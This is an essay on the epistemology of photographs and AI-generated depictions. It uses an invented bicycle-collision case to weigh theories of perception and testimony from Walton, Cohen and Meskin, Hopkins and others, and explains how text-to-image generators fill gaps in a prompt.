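# Should AI-Generated Depictions Be Treated as Testimony or as Perception?

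## Photographs, testimony and AI depictions: the basic ideas

An AI depiction is an image, video, reconstruction or written summary that an AI model produces and that presents things as being a certain way. Examples include a street scene made from a typed description, a blurred face that software has sharpened, and a one-page digest of a long interview. Many AI depictions look just like records, such as unaltered photographs, sound recordings and verbatim transcripts, whose content was fixed by the event itself. This likeness raises a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. When people form a belief by looking at an AI depiction, are they doing something like seeing for themselves, or something like taking another person's word?

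Philosophers first asked this question about ordinary pictures. Cavedon-Taylor (2013), in *Photographically based knowledge*, argued that photographs provide perceptual knowledge, while handmade pictures (drawings and paintings) provide testimonial knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* describes it as widely held that photographs and videos supply perceptual evidence, and that such evidence carries more authority than testimony. Kendall Walton made the stronger claim in 1984 that we literally see things through photographs, as if through a pane of glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) notes that this claim remains controversial.

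The answer matters because it determines whom or what a believer relies on. A pedestrian who sees a van jump a red light relies on her eyes and the light that reaches them, and if she gets it wrong, nobody has deceived her. Her husband, who hears about the van over dinner, relies on her. If she exaggerated, the fault is hers and he can complain to her. With an AI depiction, it is much less clear where a complaint should go, because the company that trained the model, whoever typed the request, and the presenter (the person or organisation that puts the depiction before an audience) all contributed. An error calls for a repair if looking at the depiction is like reading a gauge, but if it is like listening to a witness, somebody vouched for the content and may have to answer for it.

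### One collision, five depictions

An invented case helps distinguish the possibilities. Shortly before midnight, a van turns across a junction and hits a cyclist. The driver says the bicycle's front lamp was off, and the cyclist says it was on. The insurer who has to settle the claim receives five depictions.

- A phone photograph. A passer-by was photographing friends outside a restaurant and happened to catch the impact in the background. There is a point of light at the handlebars.
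- A witness's sketch. A woman who was waiting at the bus stop drew the scene from memory the next morning, with rays coming from the lamp.
- A generated image. The cyclist's nephew typed a description of the accident into an image generator and got back a photorealistic night scene. His description did not mention a lamp, but the bicycle in the picture has one, and it is on.
- A sharpened security-camera frame. A shop's camera caught the bicycle as a smear of a few dozen pixels. The shopkeeper ran the frame through an AI model, which returned a crisp bicycle with a glowing lamp.
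- An AI summary. Police officers interviewed six witnesses, and a language model condensed the transcripts into one page. One sentence on it reads that the cyclist's lamp was on.

All five present the lamp as on, and they differ in how it came to be there.

### Seeing and being told

People gain perceptual knowledge by seeing, hearing or otherwise sensing how things are, without relying on anyone's word. They gain testimonial knowledge by relying on the competence and sincerity of a person who says or depicts that something is so. If the woman at the bus stop saw the lamp, she has perceptual knowledge that it was on. The insurer who believes her sketch relies on her to have noticed the lamp, remembered it correctly and honestly drawn what she remembered.

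Testimony in this sense includes much more than what witnesses say in court, though philosophers disagree about how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several definitions. On C. A. J. Coady's, a person testifies when she offers a statement as evidence, the statement is in fact evidence for what it states, she has the relevant competence or credentials, and her audience needs evidence on some open question. Critics object that a speaker whom everybody knows to be completely unreliable still testifies, even though her words are no evidence at all. Jennifer Lackey's definition is looser. A speaker testifies if she performs an act of communication and reasonably intends to convey information partly through its content. An act of communication also counts as testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey information in that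 way, whatever the speaker intended. The sketch clearly counts as testimony on Lackey's definition. Its status is less clear on accounts that equate testifying with asserting, since people dispute whether one can assert anything with a picture.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a hearer needs before she may believe a speaker. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) illustrates the dispute with a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. Her listener has no evidence for or against her honesty.

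On the default-trust view, which philosophers call non-reductionism and which goes back to Thomas Reid, a listener may believe a speaker unless he has a reason not to. Opponents find this gullible because it seems to let readers believe whatever an anonymous blogger writes, as long as they know of no evidence against it.

The reasons-needed view, or reductionism, goes back to David Hume. It holds that a hearer must have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Opponents reply that three-year-olds have no such reasons and still learn from their parents, and that a visitor to a foreign city can find her hotel by asking someone in the street. Some philosophers take a middle position and require reasons only of adults.

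This dispute affects what treating a depiction as testimony would require of a viewer. If Hume's side is right, she needs grounds for trusting somebody before she may believe the depiction, which is more than most philosophers require when she trusts her eyes. If Reid's side is right, she may believe the depiction by default whether it counts as testimony or perception, and the classification mainly affects what should make her stop believing it.

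### Entitlements and defeaters

Philosophers use "entitlement" for this sort of default permission to believe without first checking the source, unless there is reason for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares it to the right to vote, which American citizens have from the age of eighteen without earning it, and whether or not they know they have it. Tyler Burge, in *Entitlement* (2020), defines entitlement as warrant without reason, where warrant is the good standing a belief must have to count as knowledge. He takes entitlement to be the main kind of warrant behind perceptual beliefs. Someone who sees an apple on a table does not reason from the experience to the belief that it is there. Small children and animals could not reason this way, yet they know a good deal about what is in front of them. Burge holds that we are also entitled to rely on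 what others tell us, so in his view perception and testimony start from the same position.

Philosophers agree less about what grounds the permission. On Burge's account, as Graham explains it, we may rely on a capacity such as sight because it reliably produces true beliefs in normal conditions, roughly those in which the capacity developed. A person who enters abnormal conditions without any sign of the change keeps this permission, even though the beliefs she forms there may be mostly false. Fred Dretske proposed instead that we have a right to the beliefs we cannot help forming, as long as a responsible person in our place could not have helped forming them either. Critics answer that a belief may be irresistible and still have no connection with the truth, in which case the believer is blameless but lacks anything that contributes to knowledge.

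A defeater is information that removes or weakens an entitlement. Moretti and Piazza, in *Defeaters in current epistemology*, imagine a wall that looks red. If you notice a red light shining on it, you lose your grounds for calling it red, though it may be red all the same. If the painter tells you that the wall is white, you gain a reason to think that it is not red. John Pollock, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes, called the light an undercutting sort of defeater and the painter's remark a rebutting sort. (The painter's remark is testimony, so a belief that begins in perception can fall to someone's word.)

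In the collision case, a second photograph with the handlebars dark would rebut the belief that the lamp was on, whether the insurer got that belief from the first photograph or from the sketch. But undercutting information for the photograph would concern the equipment or the file, such as a cracked lens that scatters light or signs of editing. For the sketch, it would concern the woman who drew it, who may have been drinking or may be the cyclist's sister.

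Some philosophers also use "defeater" for facts that the believer is unaware of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of widgets under a blue light. An observer who is unaware of the light may reasonably believe that a widget is blue, but even if she is right, she does not know it. Once she learns about the light, her belief is no longer reasonable. A fact that a viewer is unaware of can therefore prevent her from knowing something without making her belief unreasonable.

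### The evidential ratio

Entitlement is a matter of permission. How strongly a depiction supports a belief is a separate matter, and a simple fraction measures it. Let F be some claim, here that the lamp was on. Then

evidential ratio = (probability that the depiction shows F if F is true) ÷ (probability that the depiction shows F if F is false).

A ratio of 1 means the depiction is no evidence either way, because it was equally likely to show F whether F was true or false. The higher the ratio, the better the evidence for F.

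The numbers in this example are invented. If the lamp was on, suppose a phone photograph like this one shows a light at the handlebars 90 times in 100, with motion blur or somebody's shoulder hiding it in the other cases. If the lamp was off, suppose a light appears there 2 times in 100, because of a stray reflection or because someone has doctored the picture. The ratio for the photograph is 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45. Suppose a witness's sketch shows the lamp on 60 times in 100 if it was on, and 20 times in 100 if it was off, since people misremember, assume that a cyclist at night will have a light, or take sides. The ratio for the sketch is 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3.

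An insurer uses the ratio by multiplying it by the odds she gave F beforehand. If she began at even odds, she ends at 45 to 1 after seeing only the photograph, a probability of about 98 per cent, and at 3 to 1 after seeing only the sketch, or 75 per cent. If the driver's account had already lowered her odds to 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, the photograph would still raise the probability to about 92 per cent. The sketch would raise it to only about 43 per cent, so she should still think the lamp was more likely off than on.

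The ratio does not show whether a depiction works like perception or like testimony. A sober witness who stood two metres from the bicycle might produce a sketch with a higher ratio than a photograph taken through a wet windscreen. A photograph's ratio is not fixed either, because the bottom figure of 2 in 100 depends partly on how hard such pictures are to fake. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) attributed the general trust in video and audio clips partly to the cost and time of faking them, but already grouped photos with sketches and spoken statements as easier to fake.

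### Handmade, archival and synthetic media

The five depictions also differ in how they are made, and Millière (2022), in *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media*, classifies sounds and images on this basis. Handmade media are produced by hand or with manual tools such as brushes. Machine-made media are produced by devices whose core mechanism is not merely hand-operated, such as cameras and computers. Millière divides machine-made media into archival and synthetic media.

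Archival media record real objects and events mechanically, so a different scene would have produced a different result even if everyone involved had kept the same beliefs and wishes. This property is called belief-independence. The passer-by thought she was photographing her friends, but the small light behind them appeared in the photograph regardless of what she thought. By contrast, the woman at the bus stop would have drawn the lamp off if she had wrongly believed it was off.

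Synthetic media have a generative component. Partially synthetic media start from a recording and change it, either throughout, as a filter does, or in one place, as when an editor removes a figure from a photograph. Totally synthetic media, such as animated films, incorporate no recording. Both kinds can be made without a computer. Millière mentions a composite portrait from 1860 that put Abraham Lincoln's head on John Calhoun's body.

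On this scheme, the sketch is handmade, the phone photograph is archival, the nephew's image is totally synthetic, and the sharpened security-camera frame is partially synthetic. The scheme doesn't cover the summary of the interviews, which is text, because Millière classifies sounds and images. But one can also ask what a text's content depended on.

Millière also argues that deep learning, the technique behind current image generators, blurs the line between archival and synthetic media. Many smartphones automatically pass each picture through a trained model that reduces noise, brightens dark scenes or raises the resolution (called super-resolution), and the model can add detail that the sensor never registered. One can test super-resolution by shrinking an image, having the model enlarge it again and comparing the result with the original. In the example that Millière reproduces, a 64-fold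 enlargement, the result is strikingly similar to the original but far from identical. The model fills the gaps based on what it has learned from a very large number of other photographs, so the added detail can be typical of images in general and still be wrong about the scene.

In a related technique, some software edits a photograph by first searching for the closest match that an image generator can produce, and then editing that match. Millière shows this with a photograph of Bertrand Russell. The match is a good likeness, but the pipe in Russell's hand has disappeared, and his hair, nose and lower face have changed slightly. It looks like a lightly retouched photograph, but it contains no part of the original.

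Currie (2011), in *Photography, aesthetics of*, observed that digital manipulation blurs the distinction between photographs and handmade images because it gives people intentional control over how the picture looks. Millière points out that automatic enhancement is different, because nobody's beliefs about the scene guide it as a retoucher's would. It may also bring out real details that would be invisible in an image made from the raw sensor data. But the enhanced picture depends partly on millions of other pictures and the scenes they show, as well as on the scene in front of the camera. Millière concludes that archival and synthetic media increasingly lie on a continuum. The passer-by's photograph may lie some way along it too, if her phone brightened the street and tidied up a faint smudge of light at the handlebars before she looked at the picture.

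## Whether photographs give perceptual knowledge

On Kendall Walton's view, the insurer who opens the passer-by's photograph sees the bicycle, even though she was nowhere near the junction and the collision is long over. In *Transparent Pictures*, Walton (1984) warned readers not to take this figuratively. When we look at old family photographs, he wrote, "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves". He did not mean that anyone has the impression of a great-grandmother standing in the room, or that her photograph is a good substitute for her. He classed cameras with mirrors, telescopes and microscopes, which let people see what the naked eye cannot. A mirror lets us see what is round a corner, a telescope what is far away, and a camera what is past.

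A photograph is only loosely comparable to a pane of glass, because we can see a garden through a clean window without looking at the glass. Costello (2017), in *What's So New about the "New" Theory of Photography?*, explains that for Walton a viewer sees the subject by seeing the photograph, including its surface. She can therefore know that she is holding a piece of paper and still indirectly see the person in it.

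### Walton's two conditions

Walton's argument has three premises.

1. Part of what it is to see a thing is to have visual experiences that the thing causes in a purely mechanical way.
2. Things cause their photographs mechanically, and in the same way they cause the experiences of people who look at the photographs.
3. Things cause paintings in a more "human" way, which runs through the painter.

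He concludes that we see things through photographs and do not see them through paintings.

The argument depends mostly on the word "mechanical", which Walton later called far from clear. Magnus reports in *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2023) that Walton then restated the idea as a test of what Millière's scheme treats as belief-independence. A picture passes if a different scene would have produced a different picture even with everybody's beliefs unchanged. The passer-by's photograph passes this test, but the sketch from the bus stop does not.

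A photographer's beliefs usually explain why she took the picture, but this does not undermine the argument. Cavedon-Taylor points out in a note to another paper that beliefs can also trigger ordinary perceptions. A woman may turn her head because she believes a bus is coming, but what she then sees does not depend on that belief.

The dependence also passes down a chain of copies. In the 1890s, *McClure's Magazine* printed a portrait of the young Abraham Lincoln, a halftone reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype (an early photograph on a metal plate). Magnus argues that if one can see Lincoln in the daguerreotype, one can also see him in the halftone and in a digital scan of the halftone. Digital cameras pass the test too, since the pixels they record depend on the light entering the lens.

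However, the argument's first premise states only part of what seeing involves, so a process could be mechanical in the right way and still not count as seeing. Edwin Martin thought Walton's case insufficient, and Walton restates his objection in *Looking Again through Photographs*. Footprints, seismograph traces and photographs too badly exposed to show anything are all produced as mechanically as snapshots, but nobody sees an earthquake by looking at a seismograph's trace.

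Walton's 1984 article already contained a helpful second condition for seeing, that the things a viewer finds hard to tell apart must really look alike. He imagined a machine that takes in the light from a scene and prints a description of it. The output is belief-independent, because nobody decides what the words will be, but Walton thought it obvious that someone who reads it does not see the scene. He located the difference in the mistakes people are apt to make. A reader easily confuses "house" with "horse" or "hearse", and "cat" with "cot", because the words look or sound alike. Someone looking at the things themselves, or at photographs of them, is more likely to mistake a house for a barn or a woodshed, and a cat for a puppy.

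The seismograph fails this condition too, since two earthquakes that leave similar traces need not have looked similar to anyone who lived through them. The passer-by's photograph meets it, since an insurer looking at the photograph might mistake a gleam on a chrome bell for a lit lamp, and so might a person on the pavement. If she had a smudged printout instead, she might misread "clamp" as "lamp", but nobody looking at the junction itself would have mistaken a clamp for a lamp.

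### Seeing a thing without knowing where it is

Few philosophers have accepted that we see our dead relatives when we look at photographs of them, but they have found it hard to say why we don't. An explanation must exclude photographs without also excluding mirrors and telescopes. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll proposed that photographs differ because they don't provide information about where the things they show are in relation to the viewer. Someone who sees a coffee cup knows roughly where it is in relation to herself, whereas someone who looks at a photograph of Lincoln knows where the photograph is but learns nothing about where Lincoln is, or was, in relation to her.

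Walton replied that a viewer can see a carnation without knowing where it is, and he gave two cases. In the first, she looks at the flower through a long series of mirrors without knowing how many there are or which way they face. She has no idea in what direction the flower lies, yet everyone in this debate agrees that mirrors let us see things. In the second, the carnation is straight in front of her, but she suspects that the room is full of mirrors. She again has no idea where it is, but surely she sees it. Currie was prepared to deny that she sees the flower in the first case, but that denial is hard to accept in the second, because the flower is right in front of her.

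In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), Cohen and Meskin tried to save the appeal to location by removing the viewer's beliefs from it. The requirement that a viewer have a belief about where the object is could be weakened, for example to a belief that the flower is somewhere in the same general space, but they expected Walton to answer each weaker version with a stranger counterexample. They thought the main problem was that a viewer can lose such beliefs and still see the object. Someone who becomes a general sceptic may stop believing that there is a flower four feet away while continuing to see it. Infants and animals also see things, and it would be odd to decide without empirical evidence whether they have beliefs about location.

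They replace belief with information, understood as an objective probabilistic link. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room because the room is much more likely to be at 72°F when the thermometer reads 72 than when it does not. In the terms introduced earlier, the reading has an evidential ratio above 1. The link must also hold when the temperature changes, so that a warmer room would have produced a higher reading. The thermometer carries no information about another room that happens to be at 72°F, because warming that room would not change the reading.

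On Cohen and Meskin's account, a person sees an object only if her visual experience comes from a kind of process that carries information about where the object is in relation to her. She need not believe anything about its location. Mirrors meet this condition, even in a long series, because moving the carnation would change the image. Photographs don't, because the passer-by's picture stays the same when the insurer takes it home on the train, even though the junction is then much further away and in a different direction.

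This account draws the line where most people want it, except that it wrongly groups live video with photographs. Someone could move the monitor twenty feet on a longer cable without altering the picture, so a guard who watches an intruder on a live monitor does not, on this account, see him. Yetter Chappell (2018) rejects the account and argues that we literally see objects through mirrors, photographs and film, whether or not we can locate them. But Yetter Chappell also denies that it matters whether beliefs come between the object and the viewer. If that is right, Walton can still say that we see our dead relatives through photographs, but he loses his reason for treating photographs differently from paintings.

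Walton complained that his critics were merely stipulating what the word "see" means. Cohen and Meskin agree that arguing over the word is pointless. More usefully, they explain why photographs are good evidence, and their explanation holds whether or not anyone sees anything through photographs.

### Sources that people can recognise

Cohen and Meskin consider photographs "spatially agnostic informants", meaning that they carry information about how things look without carrying information about where those things are. Eyes and mirrors normally provide both kinds of information or neither. A mirror shows the colour of a carnation only when the flower, the glass and the viewer are suitably placed, and then it also shows the flower's position. A photograph does not depend on such an arrangement. It provides less information than a mirror, but it can still show the carnation's colour in an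 office miles away and years later.

Some paintings and drawings, such as accurate portraits and careful courtroom drawings, are also spatially agnostic informants, but people do not treat them as they treat photographs. Cohen and Meskin explain this by how viewers categorise pictures. A viewer recognises a photograph as a photograph and believes, perhaps without having put it into words, that photographs carry information about how things looked. Accurate portraits are an equally informative category, but she cannot tell by looking that a portrait belongs to it, so she classes it only as a portrait, and many portraits flatter. Drawings in bird guides are an exception that supports the explanation. Birdwatchers recognise their distinctive style and know that such pictures are accurate, so one of these drawings can settle an argument about a warbler.

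Cavedon-Taylor objected that this account conflates two incompatible ideas of what makes photographs valuable. Photographs carry information whatever anyone thinks of them, but whether they belong to a recognised category depends on viewers. He imagined a world in which people take photographs but do not treat them as sources of visual information, and argued that photographs would still be valuable there.

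Cohen and Meskin, in *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, granted the example but denied that it undermined their account. A belief can be good both because it is true, which does not depend on the believer, and because it is justified, which plausibly does. They suggested that photographs could also be good in two ways. To show what recognition adds, they imagined someone who wants to learn about a dog called Fido and can ask one informant one question. Some informants know the truth, report it honestly and are easy to identify as honest. Others are obvious charlatans. The rest are ambiguous, and nobody can tell which of them would give a true report. A sensible person would ask one of the obvious truth-tellers. If she asked an ambiguous informant who happened to be reliable, the answer would carry the information she wanted, but she would have no reason to rely on it.

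The example shows that being informative and being usable are separate merits. It also means that photographs could stop being usable without any change in how cameras work, if people could no longer tell them apart from other pictures or stopped trusting them as a category. Cohen and Meskin accept this, since they hold that the special standing of photographs depends on human psychology and on how people have used different kinds of picture over time.

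Cavedon-Taylor had also offered a simpler explanation, that far fewer conditions have to be met for a photograph to be informative than for a painting. Cohen and Meskin replied by listing what a film photograph needs: a shutter that opens and closes, film that reacts to light, working developer, stop bath and fixer, a properly dark room, and suitable paper. They argued that nobody has a method for counting such conditions, so nobody can say which list is longer. This seems right. But the painter must also keep track of how the scene looks, and nothing on the photograph's list corresponds to that condition. Cavedon-Taylor emphasizes this difference much more in a later account.

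### What the photographer never noticed

In his 2013 article, Cavedon-Taylor asked where pictures belong among the familiar sources of knowledge, instead of looking for a property that only photographs have. He classed photographs with perception and handmade pictures with testimony, and he supported this with three contrasts.

One similarity between photographs and eyesight is that people trust both by default. Shown a photograph of a bicycle with a lit lamp, people believe the lamp was lit unless they have some reason to distrust the photograph. Before they believe what a painting shows, they want to know something about the painter.

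Taken alone, this contrast is weak, because on Reid's view default assent is just as proper for testimony. Magnus gives the example of official blueprints. If they are nearly always accurate, it is sensible to believe by default what a blueprint shows about a building. The blueprint is still testimony in Cavedon-Taylor's sense, because its content passed through the beliefs of the person who drew it. Whether default assent is sensible depends on how accurate that kind of picture is, and handmade pictures can be very accurate.

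The contrast over new knowledge is harder to dismiss. A viewer can learn from a photograph something that the photographer did not know. Walton remarked on the stray chickens, facial warts and dirty dishes that photographs routinely include, and Oliver Wendell Holmes had made a similar observation in the nineteenth century. A painter includes what she has noticed. The passer-by never noticed the cyclist's lamp, so she had no knowledge of it to pass on, but the insurer can still learn about it from her photograph. The woman at the bus stop can only pass on what she knows. If she did not notice the lamp and drew it because bicycles have lamps, nobody can learn from her sketch that it was on.

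Dominic Lopes, whose argument Costello reports, points out that an artist can sometimes copy how a thing looks without relying on any concept. Galileo copied the patterns of light and dark that he saw on the moon through his telescope, and learned by copying them that the surface was pitted. His drawings therefore contained evidence of something he had not known when he began. Lopes concludes that belief-independence does not separate photographs from drawings. It does seem to separate Galileo's way of drawing from that of the woman at the bus stop, who drew from memory what she believed had been there. But a viewer can rarely tell which marks in a drawing the artist made in Galileo's way, and so can seldom make use of the difference.

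Cavedon-Taylor also appeals to who is responsible for what the viewer comes to believe. Someone who believes a witness can refer a challenge back to her. If the driver's lawyer disputes the lamp in the sketch, the insurer can ask the woman who drew it, and she must defend the lamp or withdraw it. The passer-by took no view about the lamp, so if the insurer mistakes a reflection in her photograph for a light, the mistake is the insurer's own. She is still responsible for other things, such as whether she altered the file and whether she took the photograph when and where she says she did.

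### Experience that cannot misrepresent the facts

Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, agrees that photographs resemble perception more than testimony, but he explains the resemblance without saying that we see through photographs. He starts with what philosophers call seeing-in, the experience any picture gives a viewer of being aware of a marked surface and also seeing something in it, such as a dog in a park. He claims that seeing-in is factive for traditional film photographs when everything works as it should.

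A kind of mental state is factive if every state of that kind is accurate. Perceiving is factive, so you can't perceive that a bus is full when it is half empty, even if you think you do because the passengers are all sitting on the near side. Applied to photographs, the claim is that if a viewer sees in a photograph that a river is frozen, then the river was frozen when the photograph was taken.

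For a photograph to give perceptual knowledge, every stage between the scene and the viewer must preserve information and add none. No stage may depend on what someone believes about the scene, because people make mistakes. Handmade pictures fail this requirement even when they are accurate. A courtroom artist who mistakes a woman for a man will draw a man, and even an artist who makes no mistakes relies on his own understanding of the scene.

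Photographs often mislead people. Overexposed film washes out colours, a shaken camera blurs still objects, and airbrushing has removed politicians from balconies. Hopkins replies that in each of these cases something did not work properly. He recognises that if "working properly" just means "producing a true picture", his claim is trivial and applies equally to drawings. So he tries to define proper working at each stage without mentioning truth. The shutter must admit enough light to leave a differentiated pattern on the film, but not so much that the pattern is lost. The lens must focus rays from the chosen object on the film. The developer must leave the film in the chemicals long enough to bring the pattern out. These rules exist because people want accurate pictures, but one can state them and check that they were followed without knowing what was in front of the camera. No such rules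 exist for the courtroom artist. The only rule that would guarantee an accurate sketch is to draw things as they are, which again defines proper working in terms of truth.

If Hopkins is right, when a belief based on a sound photograph is true, its truth is no accident, which is what knowledge requires. The viewer still takes a risk, since she usually cannot check that every stage went well. Hopkins compares her to someone who pictures a childhood event but does not know whether she remembers it or has imagined it from family stories. Once she decides that it is a memory, the event feels closer. He thinks photographs likewise feel intimate because viewers take them to be a kind of picture whose accuracy is guaranteed.

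Hopkins admits that his grounds are not conclusive, and the case of the lookalike challenges them. A viewer sees a member of the royal family in a photograph of a woman who merely resembles her. The camera, film and print all worked properly, so Hopkins has to put the fault in the viewer's experience. He says that she ought to see in the picture what fits how it was produced. This rule works for a blurred photograph, where she should see blurred outlines and then infer that the camera shook. With the lookalike, it is hard to say what she did wrong except that she saw the wrong woman, and a rule against that just requires her to get the facts right.

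The difficulty is smaller if the guarantee covers only how things looked. In the passer-by's photograph, the insurer can see that there was a point of light at the handlebars. The insurer must infer that the light came from a lamp, and that inference can be wrong even if every part of the phone worked perfectly. The guarantee also holds only if no stage of the process fills in what it failed to record, and Hopkins already doubted that this condition is met by digital cameras that estimate colours.

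### Human decisions in the photographic process

Nearly a decade before Walton's article, Snyder and Allen (1975), in *Photography, Vision, and Representation*, argued against the idea that objects print their own images on film. An object has no single image for film to record, because how a scene looks in a photograph depends on the choice of lens, distance, focus and exposure. These choices can make the same man look large or small in the same room. With a cheap snapshot camera, the manufacturer has already made them for the buyer. Even the rectangular frame is a choice, since a round lens projects a round image, which makers of earlier drawing devices cropped to suit painters' habits.

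Some people defend photographs by saying that they show what we would have seen had we been there. Snyder and Allen add the conditions this requires. We would have to have looked for one instant, with one eye closed and the head still, and our eyes would need the equivalent of a particular lens and our vision the tones of a particular film. With those conditions added, the claim is only that we would see what cameras show if we saw as cameras do. Others appeal to the physical process, which is supposed to make a photograph a dependable trace of what happened even where it looks like nothing that anyone saw. Snyder and Allen's best example against this is the photofinish. The camera at a racetrack has no shutter. A motor draws the film past a narrow slit aimed at the finish line, so the film records each horse as it crosses. Every part of the picture shows the finish line, at successive moments,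 and the gaps between the horses are gaps in time, even though the picture looks like a snapshot of five horses strung out along a track. The operator usually matches the film's speed to that of the horses so that they don't look stretched or squashed.

The photo-finish picture is entirely reliable about the order of finish, but a viewer who does not know how it was made will misread it. Snyder and Allen's simpler example is two exposures of the same scene, one right for a face in sunlight and the other for a face in shade. Both are equally good as traces of light, and so is a frame so overexposed that it shows nothing. Because the physical account fits all of these pictures, Snyder and Allen think it explains nothing about why we value one over another.

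Dawn Wilson, who earlier published as Dawn Phillips, rejects the usual view that the camera takes a photograph of an event and everything afterwards is copying. As Costello sets out her alternative, light from the scene first forms an image inside the camera, and this image changes as the scene does. Film or a sensor then records information from that light, a step she calls the photographic event. No photograph exists until the film has been treated with chemicals or software has turned the sensor's charges into a visible picture. Software could in principle turn the same charges into sound instead. The image in the camera behaves like a mirror image. If the camera pointed at the Eiffel Tower all week, that image would change with the weather, whereas a holiday snapshot taken in sunshine stays sunny. On Wilson's diagnosis, philosophers who liken photographs to mirrors have mistaken an intermediate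 stage for the finished product.

If she is right, there is no untouched original for processing to spoil, because no image is visible without processing. Darkroom techniques such as shielding part of a print from the light then count as photography, although they depend on someone's judgement about how the picture should look. Lopes goes further and counts Gerhard Richter's *Betty*, a painting made from a projected slide, as a photograph. Costello questions how far this can extend by imagining that Richter projects a postcard of Cologne Cathedral, paints the image, and then scrapes and smears the canvas until only grey is left. The grey canvas also originates in a recording of light, but it gives no information about the cathedral.

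These writers mainly wanted to defend photography as an art against Roger Scruton's argument that a pure photograph cannot express a thought about its subject. Costello concedes that the defence has a drawback, since explaining photographic art would not make up for leaving it a mystery why courts and hospitals trust photographs. Lopes answers that such institutions impose their own rules on photographers. Catharine Abell, in *The New Theory of Photography*, by Abell, Atencia-Linares and colleagues (2018), replies that to explain what photographs can teach us, the theory itself must restrict how a photographer may turn the recorded information into a picture.

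The decisions that Snyder and Allen describe seem to leave photographs largely belief-independent, because they are mostly about how to record a scene. The woman at the bus stop, by contrast, had to decide what had been in the scene. The racetrack operator chooses the speed of the film, but his opinion about which horse won has no effect on the picture, so the photograph can show a winner nobody expected.

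Some of a photographer's choices, however, affect which features of the scene the picture records. Abell and colleagues discuss Costello's example of Lee Friedlander's photographs of flower stems in vases, in which only a thin slice of the scene is in focus. An extra stem at the back of a vase would have made no difference to the picture unless Friedlander had noticed it and changed the focus to bring it out. His photographs therefore depend on the scene for some features and not for others, and so does the passer-by's. If her phone had set a very short exposure, a weak lamp might have left no mark, and dark handlebars would then have been poor evidence that it was off. Belief-independence therefore has to be judged separately for each feature of a photograph, given the settings used.

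### If "seeing" is the wrong word

Magnus is unsure whether we see Lincoln in a photograph and thinks this is mainly a question about the word "see". Even if Currie and Carroll are right that we do not see him, looking at his photograph is like looking at a coffee cup in a way that looking at his painted portrait is not. With the photograph and the cup, what the viewer sees does not depend on someone else's beliefs about the object.

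Others who reject Walton's claim keep much the same point. Anscomb (2019), in *On the Significance of Automaticity in Image-Making Practices*, denies that viewers perceive the subject of a photograph even indirectly. She holds that photographs tend to work as "perceptual evidence" because they depend naturally on their subjects and preserve real likenesses between things. These are Walton's two conditions, which she uses to support a weaker claim. She adds that a viewer's warrant for believing a picture depends on its context as well as its origin. Abell (2010), in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, holds that being typically reliable and rich in information, including easily overlooked details, is enough to give photographs their epistemic value. Wilson also accepts that some photographs show definite features of a scene because the scene had those features. In *Against Imprinting*, she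 rejects the idea that a photograph is an imprint left by light, and looks for its value as evidence in the separate stages of registering and rendering.

A viewer has to trust people about some things. Walton himself said that we must assume "no monkey business was involved in the processing", and Regina Rini has suggested that the spread of convincing fakes may already have reduced photographs to testimony. Magnus answers that this confuses the question of whether an image is an unaltered photograph with the question of what it shows. A viewer may need to take someone's word on the first question, or she may look into the image's history herself. Either way, if the image is an unaltered photograph, she needs nobody's word for what it shows. The insurer may have to rely on the passer-by for where and when she took the picture and whether she edited it, but cannot rely on her about the lamp,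 because the passer-by was looking at her friends.

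## Images generated from a text prompt

The nephew's picture of the collision looks much like the passer-by's photograph, but no light from the junction went into making it. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion such pictures a week with the company's tools. Following the nephew's picture from the model's training to the saved file helps show what anyone can learn from it. At each step, its content may depend on the world, on what somebody believed, or on chance.

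### From captions to a picture

Developers first train a model on a very large number of captioned images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document, lists its data sources as publicly available material from the internet, material from third parties, and material provided by users, trainers and researchers. Photographs depend on the scenes in front of the cameras, while paintings and drawings depend on what their makers believed. Captions usually depend on beliefs too, since somebody had to recognise Abraham Lincoln before writing his name beside the picture. Training adjusts the model until it links words with shapes, colours and textures. It also gives the model a learned prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before using information about the particular case. For a bicycle at night, it may well assign a high probability to a lit lamp.

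Image-generating software turns the words of a prompt into numbers. *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI* (2025) explains that diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, convert text and images into similar data points in a shared "latent space". This lets the words steer the picture. What the nephew typed depended on his beliefs about the accident. But a prompt leaves most of a scene unspecified, as the nephew's left the lamp. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) gives the example "A robot and its pet in a tree", which does not specify the kind of animal, the angle of view or the visual style.

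The generator fills such gaps as it turns random noise into an image. During training, software adds varying amounts of noise to pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise in each one. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. Guided by the prompt, the model estimates the noise to remove, the software removes some of it, and the two steps repeat until a clean image is left. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt can produce a lit lamp on one run and a dark bicycle on the next. Some systems build a picture piece by piece instead, but they also choose the pieces partly at random. The lamp in the nephew's picture therefore came from the learned prior, which made it likely, and from chance.

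The user can then choose among the results. In a typical session, as Magnus describes it, the user generates several images, picks one as the input for the next round, perhaps rewords the prompt, and repeats the process until he is satisfied. His beliefs and wishes affect every choice. In *Growing the Image*, Young and Terrone (2024) compare making images with generative AI to gardening, and a gardener also decides what to keep without shaping each leaf.

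Selection can have a large effect. Suppose 70 per cent of pictures from the nephew's prompt show a lit lamp. If he generates four, the probability that at least one shows the lamp lit is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99 per cent. If he wanted a picture with the lamp on, he would almost certainly get one, even if the real lamp had been off.

### Language models and web searches

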